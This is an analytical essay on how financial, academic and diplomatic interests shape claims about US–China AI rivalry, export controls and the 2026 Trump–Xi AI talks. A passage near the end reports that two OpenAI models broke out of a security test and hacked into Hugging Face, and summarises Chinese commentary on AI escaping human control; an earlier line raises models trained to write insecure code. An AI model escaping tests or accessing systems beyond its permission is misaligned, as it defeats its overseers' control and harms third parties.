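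Elon Musk has been more open about his interests. In 2023, when Tesla was making more cars in Shanghai than anywhere else, he told two members of Congress in an online discussion that China would be willing to join an international framework for regulating AI. He volunteered that he had "vested interests" in the country, so a listener could allow for them, as the official in Crawford and Sobel's model does. His prediction gained some support less than four months later, when China signed an international declaration on AI safety in Britain, although signing a declaration is a much smaller step than accepting regulation.

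### Investors and ByteDance

Investors in Chinese AI companies profit when those companies succeed, so they benefit if American officials see the companies as ordinary businesses. In February 2024 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of five American venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. The committee found that the firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies it considered a security concern, including $1.9 billion in AI companies. Sequoia and GGV had already announced that they would separate their Chinese and American businesses. The separations removed much of the American partners' financial reason to defend Chinese investments.

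Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 forbid Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop the most powerful AI models or models for military use, and require them to report some investments in companies that develop smaller models. In December 2025 Congress gave these restrictions a firmer legal basis by passing the COINS Act, which gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thanked Congress for the act. ChinaTalk reports that he finds it "very useful" to be able to refer complaints to Congress when he negotiates with China.

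The 2025 rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares, so fund managers can still have large stakes in Chinese AI, particularly since the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rules therefore reduce the incentive to speak well of Chinese laboratories for venture capitalists who can't legally invest in them, but not for managers of listed shares.

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, is the best-known example of a fund manager who has described China mildly. When an interviewer asked him in November 2021 about the Chinese government making people disappear, he compared the government to a "strict parent". Bridgewater was raising money from Chinese investors at the time. Dalio later said he had answered badly. The remark concerned human rights, so it is evidence of how he described Beijing's character but little evidence of his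 view of AI.

The clearest link between an investment and a political campaign involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok and also develops AI models. Susquehanna, the trading firm co-founded by Jeff Yass, owned about 15% of ByteDance when Congress took up a bill in early 2024 to force the sale of TikTok's American business. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that Yass has funded for years, campaigned against the bill. Donald Trump did too, although he had tried to ban TikTok as president in 2020. He publicly changed his position shortly after meeting Yass in March 2024, but said they hadn't discussed TikTok.

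ByteDance spent about $8.7 million on lobbying in Washington in 2023, well above what Nvidia spent in 2025. It argued that TikTok kept American users' data safe and that Beijing had no control over the app, which amounts to playing down US–China hostility. The campaign failed in Congress, which passed the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban by large majorities in April 2024. ByteDance did better afterwards, as Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement and the deal completed in January 2026 let it keep just under 20% of the new American company.

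ByteDance now has a second interest in US policy because it is one of the biggest Chinese buyers of AI chips. The remote access rule of November 2026 threatens its use of data centres abroad. But a Chinese company that asked for more chips would give supporters of export controls proof that the controls hurt, so ByteDance has good reason to let its American suppliers argue against them.

### American companies that build on Chinese models

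Companies that use Chinese AI models have a newer interest in playing down the competition. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

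These companies save money as long as nobody restricts the models. They therefore have a reason to say that Chinese models are good, which makes the American lead look small, and safe to use, which makes the stakes look small. They have a strong case on quality. In Raschka's comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American one. A business spending its own money also has good reason to check whether a cheaper model works, so its decision to use one is better evidence of quality than its chief executive's praise.

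A company's choice to use a Chinese model is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The company can run an open-weight model on its own American servers, so its customers' data needn't go to China. But it can't easily tell whether the developer trained the model to write insecure code in certain circumstances, and it would suffer only part of the harm if a flaw spread through many companies at once. It may therefore sincerely judge the overall risk to be small because it considers only its own share.

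### Does money in China predict a company's position?

A firm's revenue from China only loosely predicts its position on export controls. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act, according to Freifeld's sources. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held closed meetings with members of the House and Senate committees that handle export controls. Micron has sold chips in China for many years, so based on Chinese revenue alone, one would expect it to oppose the bill.

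The difference is due to Micron's competitors. YMTC and another Chinese company, CXMT, are growing quickly in memory chips, and the bill would make it harder for them to buy and repair equipment. Micron also has less to lose in China than it once had, because in 2023 Beijing barred operators of important infrastructure from buying its products. Micron tells lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory chips as it did solar panels. Micron's warning and ASML's reassurance each serve the interests of the company making them, so they deserve the same scrutiny.

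Micron's lobbying for a ban on foreign equipment is some evidence that controls don't backfire. If the ban mainly made Chinese industry stronger, Micron would be among the first to suffer. It knows the memory business well and evidently expects the ban to hold its rivals back. But it might care more about the next five years than the next twenty, so its support is weak evidence about the long run.

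Amazon and Microsoft, which both do business in China, are a second exception. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that both supported the GAIN AI Act. They buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. Concern for national security may also have played a part, though it coincided with their commercial interests.

A company's expected gain from a particular rule therefore predicts its position better than its Chinese revenue does. The American equipment makers had reason to support the part of the MATCH Act that would bind their foreign rivals but oppose the part that would have banned their own sales. These cases are conspicuous, though, and companies that speak up are not typical of those with money in China. Many, like Apple, say little in public, and a trade body's statement can hide disagreement among its members.

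The remote access rule, now open for comment, could reduce revenue for any cloud company with large Chinese customers abroad. The companies' comments could therefore show whether they support limits on China in general or only limits on other companies' sales.

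## Academics who depend on work with Chinese colleagues

University researchers seldom sell anything to China, but many would lose something if the rivalry hardened further, such as students, co-authors, data, visas, conference invitations or grants. Professors need students to run experiments and write papers. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), students from China earned 17% of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, and about 87% of Chinese graduates have stayed to work in the United States. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that fewer Chinese students now come. Some scientists of Chinese descent also fear prosecution.

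Three groups of academics depend on China in different ways:

- AI researchers with Chinese co-authors need Washington to tolerate joint research.
- China specialists, mostly social scientists and historians, need Beijing to let them into the country and its archives.
- Organisers of unofficial US–China dialogues on AI safety need both governments to think that talking is worthwhile.

Academics who defend cooperation usually argue that it benefits both countries and that keeping most research open does little harm to security. Some also object to the word "race". *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) describes a competition between two research systems rather than a zero-sum race for individual scientists, and warns that restrictions may weaken the American system more than the Chinese one.

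### Does collaboration produce better AI research?

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence that both sides benefit, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. They examined 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021, assigned each to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory, and counted its citations over two years. Throughout the period, papers led from China attracted more citations when they had an American co-author. For papers led from the United States, a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but brought a significant gain in the last five years.

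Joint papers might do well only because stronger researchers write them. Joint teams are larger, and the Chinese scientists who lead them more often work at a top institution. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared joint papers with others that had the same year, team size and last-author affiliation, and the advantage remained. It also remained when they compared papers by the same last author, so better laboratory heads can't explain all of it.

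Better co-authors might explain the apparent advantage of joint papers, however. The study found that AI scientists who had moved between the two countries were more productive and had more impact than colleagues who hadn't, and that they kept working with people in the country they had left. US-based scientists who had come from China collaborated with colleagues there at a rate of 42%, against 1.5% for similar scientists who hadn't come from China. A joint paper is therefore more likely to include an unusually good co-author, who might have improved a purely American paper just as much. Laboratory heads may also save their most promising projects for distant partners, because minor ones aren't worth the late-night calls.

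Citations reflect how many people a researcher knows as well as the quality of the work. AlShebli and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding citations from the lead author's country, but they still counted citations from the co-author's country. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading conferences where reviewers don't see authors' names. This is better evidence of quality, although the percentages aren't adjusted for differences between institutions.

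So the checks rule out the simplest kinds of selection, but the study can't show that collaboration caused the remaining gain. The gain also isn't unique to this pair of countries. China did even better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada, while China was America's best partner. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that America may therefore have more to lose from a split, but say this needs more research. None of the four researchers works at a Chinese university and two are in Abu Dhabi, so they have less at stake than most people who cite them. Their data end before the boom in large language models, which moved much of the most important research into companies that publish little.

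### How much joint research there is

Researchers in China and the United States write more AI papers together than those in any other two countries, but the number depends heavily on what counts as an AI paper. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, counted 13,631 joint articles from 2003 to 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration*). A Georgetown University database shows more than 46,000 in a single decade (Jassem, 2025, *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry*).

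By the government's count, joint articles made up about 10% of American AI output and 5% of Chinese output, so American researchers depended on the partnership about twice as much. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) puts the share of China's AI papers with American co-authors higher, at just under 12%, but also finds that Chinese authors wrote more than 70% of all China's AI papers without foreign help. Losing a partner can badly damage a researcher's career, but ending all joint work would probably slow Chinese AI only a little.

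The most recent figure comes from NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers presented there in 2025, about 3%, had authors at institutions in both countries. Across all the sciences, joint papers have fallen by some 20% in recent years, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. (Quincy is a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy.)

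Jassem concludes from the Georgetown count that the two countries are "far from being locked in a tech war". The count shows that many university scientists get on well, but it can't support that conclusion, because the companies competing to build the strongest models don't write papers together, and neither do armies. Objections to the word "race" are more convincing when they concern basic research, where a discovery in one country is soon available in the other.

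### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a rule that seemed to bar submissions from any institution under US sanctions. It would have excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott.

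The organisers backed down after four days and apologised. They said they had meant to exclude only people and groups on a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), which found that the damage persisted weeks later. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, a government-affiliated body, had stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend. It had also announced that it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference when assessing researchers for future funding, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, another WIRED report. At least six scholars publicly refused to help oversee peer review.

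Those scholars gave up prestigious work, which would normally make their protest more credible. But a Chinese scientist who ignored the boycott risked losing money and credit at home, so an outsider can't tell whether they acted from conviction or prudence. The association's response also shows that Beijing, like Washington, can penalize scientists for working with the other side. Academics who need Chinese partners have an obvious reason to stress the American restrictions and say less about the Chinese ones. Some resist that incentive. The Quincy Institute argues for openness but also describes how China has moved from joining global research networks to using them as a strategic instrument.

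### Investigations, fear and lost output

Scientists of Chinese descent in America can face investigation and arrest. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Xie and colleagues report that it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against some two dozen. Most cases concerned failures to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Police arrested Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and his laboratory closed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later.

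Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

These percentages are probably too high for the whole group. The researchers couldn't draw a random sample, and they warn that frightened people may have been more willing to respond. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which scientists founded in response to Chen's case. Two of the study's authors chair the forum's data and research committee, according to its *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023).

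Scientists' actions are better evidence than their survey answers. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. But returns to China had already been rising steadily for years as Chinese universities offered more money and status, so the investigations explain only part of the increase.

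In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues measured how scientists' output changed after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, began investigating undisclosed foreign support in 2018. They compared 35,140 US life scientists who had coauthored papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had coauthored only with colleagues in other foreign countries. If the investigations reduced output, the first group's output should have fallen relative to the second's after 2018.

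Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer papers, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018, and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. China's strict pandemic rules may have widened it later, because they hurt people with Chinese partners most. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had become reluctant to start projects with China and had moved to other topics.

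The study gives solid evidence that political suspicion can damage American research, but that evidence comes from medicine and biology, and AI may differ. It also measures only the harm to research, not any gain in security. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected in America grew more slowly in China too. An advocate of openness can read that as harm to everyone, while a hawk can read it as a success that also hurt America.

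Fear may also affect what these scientists say in public. In Xie's survey, 37% of respondents worried that the American or Chinese government might retaliate against their family, friends or collaborators for something they said or did. People with that worry have good reason to say nothing about either government, so the academics who speak up about China may not be typical.

### China specialists and self-censorship

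Critics accuse China specialists of keeping quiet to protect their visas. In September 2018 a Washington Post editorial, quoted by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2018), said that America's leading China experts "often remain silent as its regime becomes ever more repressive". Until then the argument had relied on anecdotes.

Greitens and Truex (2019), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, collected the first systematic data. In 2018 they invited 1,967 social scientists and historians outside mainland China to take a survey, and 562 completed it. Over the previous ten years, 9% of respondents had received an "invitation to tea", meaning an interview with the authorities, and about 5% had experienced trouble getting a visa. Only 12 believed Beijing had banned them. Problems with archives were more common, and 26% of those who used them reported a refusal.

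A small chance of losing access can still change behaviour, especially if the limits are unclear. Two-thirds of the scholars thought their research was sensitive, although most had never had any direct indication of this from the Chinese government. Greitens and Truex suggest that delaying a scholar's visa may be a better way to control them than a ban, because a banned scholar has no access left to lose.

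About 70% of the respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field. Nearly half had described a project differently while in China, 24% had shifted one towards a less sensitive subject and 16% had abandoned one. Many scholars said they changed their descriptions to protect the Chinese people they interviewed, which makes the practice less of a warning sign than it would normally be. They distinguished careful wording in Beijing from altering findings in print. They were less united about whether scholars should criticise China in newspapers. Some regarded that as optional, and the Post's accusation was about this kind of silence.

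Scholars with more to lose were more cautious. Among Chinese citizens, 35% had moved a project to a less sensitive subject, compared with 22% of others. The figures were 38% for graduate students and 20% for full professors. One would expect this pattern if dependence affects scholarship, but these groups may also choose different topics and methods. The scholars reported that career demands and funding influenced their research more than political pressure did. The demands of tenure and promotion were very important to 41% and funding to 35%, while 20% said the same of pressure from China.

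The survey can't reliably count scholars who trim their conclusions, because they may not admit it, even to themselves. It is also old, and Truex, in *Researching China in Hard Times*, doubts that its figures still hold, because the pandemic kept most foreign researchers out through 2022 and new security laws make collecting data riskier. Ito Lim (2026), in *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, reports that access has shrunk significantly and cites evidence of self-censorship among scholars inside China. Foreign specialists who can't visit rely more on what those colleagues write, so even those who don't fear Beijing can repeat a cautious Chinese account.

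Greitens and Truex didn't ask about AI. The people who thought they had been banned worked on subjects such as human rights, Tibet, Taiwan and elite politics. If the same limits apply to technology, specialists who fear losing access are more likely to keep quiet about AI in surveillance or military planning than about how many chips Huawei makes. Outsiders would then hear less about China's hostility and the military stakes, but estimates of the American lead would change little.

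### Organisers of unofficial dialogues

Senior Western and Chinese computer scientists have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Unlike official talks, these meetings don't bind either government, so participants can explore ideas that diplomats can't yet endorse. Huang, whose company sells chips, also told Patel that researchers in the two countries should talk to each other.

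An organiser's standing and funding depend on people believing that the meetings are useful. Scholars from Chinese state institutions usually need permission to attend, and an organiser who publicly called them mouthpieces would soon have nobody to invite. Even an honest organiser can be misled by who attends, because organisers invite Chinese experts who worry about AI, and Beijing approves those it trusts to represent the country well. After meeting fifty sincere, worried Chinese scientists, an organiser could easily overestimate how much the companies and officials who make the decisions share their worry.

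Organisers also know things outsiders don't, such as which proposals Chinese participants reject in private. That makes their reports of disagreement especially valuable, since disagreement is bad news for the dialogue. Nobody has shown that organisers misjudge Beijing's intentions or that the meetings change policy.

Little safety research is at risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been the United States' largest foreign research partner since 2017, but most American safety research has no foreign co-authors. The danger also depends on the subject. A method for checking that both countries are keeping an agreement would help both, while a method that makes AI follow orders more reliably could also improve a weapon.

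### Research with military-linked institutions

The most serious challenge to the claim that openness does little harm to security comes from the House committee on China, which also investigated DeepSeek and the equipment makers. The committee looked for papers that acknowledged American government support and were written with Chinese partners.

| Funder | Papers with Chinese partners, June 2023 to June 2025 | Papers with partners tied to China's military or defence industry |
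|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | More than 1,400 | About 800 |
| Energy Department | About 4,350 | About 2,200 |

The first row comes from the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) and the second from the committee's *Containment Breach*. US Navy and Army research offices helped fund a project on high-stakes decisions in uncertain conditions. The partners included Beihang University, one of seven Chinese universities known for close military ties. The committee also found that the Defense Department lets its grant holders do basic research with organisations on the department's own list of security threats.

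These findings show that some joint research involves China's military, but they don't measure the harm. The committee counted published papers, which Chinese engineers could have read anyway, and a joint paper doesn't prove that American money went to the Chinese authors. The real risk, which nobody has measured, is what people learn by working together but leave out of the paper, such as which approaches failed.

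The House Select Committee on China has interests of its own, since its prominence and its bills depend on public alarm about China. Some of its evidence is weak. One key example in its *Select Committee Investigation* (2026), which concerns Harvard, is a seminar "potentially attended" by a Chinese paramilitary group under US sanctions.

Defenders of openness also have a gap in their evidence. Thorp (2022), who edits the journal Science, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing prematurely to China. That is a good reason to doubt that campus espionage was common. But the House committee is worried mainly about legal, public research, and a lack of espionage cases doesn't address that concern.

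The claim that both countries benefit from collaboration weakens the claim that openness is safe. If an American co-author improves Chinese AI papers, as AlShebli's results suggest, that presumably includes papers from Beihang. An academic can reasonably argue that America gains enough overall to justify this. It is harder to argue that the Chinese army gains nothing when Chinese scientists learn a lot from the partnership.

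Some advocates of openness have moved towards this more careful position. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose that scientists sort joint projects by risk, with those in the top category ruled out on security grounds. That concession would end some of their colleagues' projects, but it leaves a disagreement with the House committee over which projects to rule out and who should decide.

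### Comparing scholars with and without access

The people who know most about Chinese research often depend on it, so when they agree that the danger is modest, their agreement could reflect knowledge or self-interest. It is hard to tell which by comparing them with scholars who have lost access, because Beijing tends to shut out people who already criticise it, and anyone kept out for years also knows less about the country.

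The pandemic offers a fairer test of whether worry about visas softens what specialists write, because it closed China to critics and friends alike. If it does, their published views should have hardened after 2020 and softened again when the border reopened. The test is still imperfect, because most specialists expected to go back one day, and China's crackdown in Hong Kong gave them other good reasons to become more critical in those years. None of the studies described here compares specialists' views before, during and after the closure, so how far dependence on China distorts academic assessments of its AI remains an open question.

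Scholars without Chinese ties aren't neutral either. Defence agencies pay for research on threats, and an academic who plays down the threat may find the next grant harder to win. Truex wonders whether the US government values expertise on China or wants voices that confirm what it already believes. He complains that many of the new "China experts" in Washington have never been to the country and don't speak Mandarin. He has a stake in that complaint as a China scholar, but specialists whose income depends on alarm about China should be scrutinised as closely as those who need a Chinese visa.

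## Chinese diplomacy that promotes cooperation

Chinese officials tell foreign audiences that AI carries shared dangers, that countries should manage them together, and that attempts to hold China back hurt everyone. Beijing stands to gain technology, time and prestige if other governments agree. Chinese officials play down the hostility between China and the United States, but unlike Huang, who told Americans not to worry about military use, they often stress how dangerous AI could become.

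### What Beijing has proposed

Xi Jinping announced China's main proposal in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its limits on chip sales. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a short list of principles, several of which would fit a Western statement on AI safety. Developers should test systems according to their risk, AI should always remain under human control, and major powers should be careful with military uses. Other principles set out what China wants for itself. All countries should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their "social system", and none should form exclusive groups to obstruct others. The ministry also objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which plainly covers export controls, although the word "chip" never appears.

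At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, Beijing released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point document that gives more space to spreading AI, through data centres, power supplies and open-source software, than to restraining it. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

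The organization now exists. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) counted 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and reported that the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

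In 2023 Beijing supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI, but the new body is outside the UN. Beijing can reply that the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that any sovereign state may join, as PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes. But the organization will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and that would make it easier for China to steer.

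CGTN also called the organization an answer to the Global South, and Washington has helped make that appeal persuasive by requiring licences since November for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members. Officials there can share China's dislike of such barriers without admiring China. However, an organization without the United States can't restrain competition between the two countries that build the most powerful models. Its founding is therefore better evidence that Beijing wants standing abroad than that it wants to prevent accidents.

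### Objections to a race, and to chip controls

Chinese officials usually describe an AI race as a mistake that other countries are making. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries was an obvious danger. About a week before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay for the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, 青原 (2026) told governments to stop thinking of AI as a tool and a weapon in a contest.

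The objection to racing comes with an objection to export controls. 青原 complained that certain countries had imposed round after round of these controls, and blamed this conduct for the lack of progress on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. On this view, chip controls themselves threaten safety.

The Commerce Ministry linked diplomacy to chips even more directly when Washington restricted remote access. Its spokesperson said the American approach "departs from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", Tao and Chi reported. But the summit results listed that September in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) include no American promise about chips. The ministry apparently stretched a general agreement on stable relations to cover a concession Washington hadn't made.

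### What Beijing stands to gain

China has a motive to promote cooperation because an end to export controls would give it access to technology. But Beijing has discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so it probably cares less about buying from Nvidia again than about being free to buy what China can't yet make, above all the best chipmaking machines.

Beijing could also gain time. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months, so they would soon catch up if both countries agreed to cap the power of new models. That agreement would at least bind China too, whereas if Washington loosened its export controls merely in exchange for more talks, China would gain computing power without giving anything up.

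Beijing gives up little by standing with developing countries. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and describes most developing countries as effectively outside the field. This groups China with the excluded countries, although Chinese companies make the world's strongest open-weight models.

China also shares other countries' interest in avoiding AI accidents. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do as much damage in China as in America, and a ruling party so concerned with control has particular reason to fear that. Unlike China's other interests in cooperation, this one gives the government a reason to assess the danger accurately, because it will suffer if it misjudges it.

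Some Chinese scholars openly discuss how talk of AI risk serves national interests. An essay from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American warnings about "frontier models" make Silicon Valley companies look indispensable, while European talk of ethics suits a continent that specialises in regulation. It adds that China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. This last claim is the most credible of the three because it makes the scholars' own government's slogan look less selfless.

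### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi held three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, which would be the first under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were. Negotiators discussed AI in September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Holding the two talks together made it easier for either side to trade a concession on safety for one on commerce.

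At the Washington summit later that month, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Beijing called dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The White House named the planned meeting the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

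*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), China's official account of the Shenzhen summit, casts doubt on that last claim. It attributes the term "artificial intelligence" to Xi and "super intelligence" only to Trump. The difference in wording hardly matters, but it shows the risk of treating one government's account of an agreement as the other's promise.

The same problem affects the most important claim about Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on basic safeguards. The Chinese account mentions neither agreement. According to 杨 and 王, Xi said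 the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

Xi may have agreed to more in private, and Bessent had a reason to return with a result. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Until Beijing publishes such a promise, outsiders can't count it as a limit China has accepted.

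Beijing isn't solely responsible for these limited results. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the meeting since October. But Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over chips remained unresolved.

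The timing of the summit also weakens 青原's claim that export controls prevent cooperation on safety. Washington announced its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump. Xi still called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks. In the published account he didn't mention chips, and on trade he asked only that each side address the other's concerns.

### What party publications say in Chinese

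If China's talk of cooperation were meant only for foreigners, Chinese-language texts should present AI as a contest to win and say little about its dangers. They do present it as a contest. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published by 红旗文稿, a sister journal of Qiushi, includes an article by Yang Jianlei on China's path in AI. Yang wants China to lead other countries rather than follow them, and counts on its electricity supply, its factories and the state's ability to concentrate resources.

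Yang also admits that China still depends on foreign high-end training chips and that its own chips and software don't yet work together well enough. This is useful evidence about the effect of export controls, because Yang was trying to encourage Chinese readers and had little reason to exaggerate a weakness. Yang adds that outside pressure often stimulates innovation, and Huang also argues this.

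The English-language Global Times puts more weight on what Chinese chips can already do. But its article also quotes Chen Jing's estimate that existing H20 and H200 chips could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to 12 months, which implies that the companies still rely on them. Foreign and Chinese readers therefore get much the same facts with a different emphasis.

Other writers openly describe AI as a race. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay published by a Chinese reading society, 周 (2026) describes an escalating race between models, lists tests on which Chinese models beat American ones, and says the gap keeps narrowing. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators even said that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

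Chinese officials who tell foreigners not to race are objecting mainly to America's methods, since the party tells Chinese readers in its own publications that their country should try to lead. A government can honestly want both to be first and to have rules that prevent accidents. But a foreigner who heard only the diplomats would underestimate how competitive China's aims are.

The Chinese texts on the dangers of AI don't fit the theory that cooperation is only talk for foreigners. In January 2026, the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a discussion of superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. This was four months before Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks.

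A more detailed warning followed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on Qiushi's website, 钟 (2026) explained how a system could pursue an innocent goal through hundreds of small steps that its designers never imagined. The commentary cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes human control completely, and Yann LeCun's opposing view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. 钟 sided with Hinton, at least in calling the risk real, but also blamed America's market-led policy for giving too little attention to safety, and ended by complaining about governments that stretch the idea of national security.

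That commentary clashes in tone with Yang's article from the month before. Yang called the panic about machines replacing humans a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and insisted that AI is a tool without a will of its own. The two views don't strictly conflict, because a tool can get out of control without having a will. But the difference in tone suggests the party had no single line on how frightened its readers should be.

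青原 gave the strongest warning, in an essay of 16 November. 青原 warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. Qiushi, which published the essay, belongs to the party's Central Committee, so the claim carries more authority than it would in an ordinary newspaper. Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, republished the first part of the essay separately as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). This shorter version includes the warning about human survival but omits the complaint about export controls, which is in the second part.

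But the warning about survival takes up one sentence in a long essay, and the remedies don't match it. 青原 proposes starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might build trust, a sensible first step for rival governments, but they wouldn't stop a model from escaping control. The essay also calls for red lines without saying where they should be.

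Comparing audiences is of limited use here because foreign analysts also read Qiushi. The essay appeared three days before Xi discussed AI with Trump, and the editors may have had American readers in mind. There is less reason to suspect this of the January discussion in People's Daily.

### Acts that cost something

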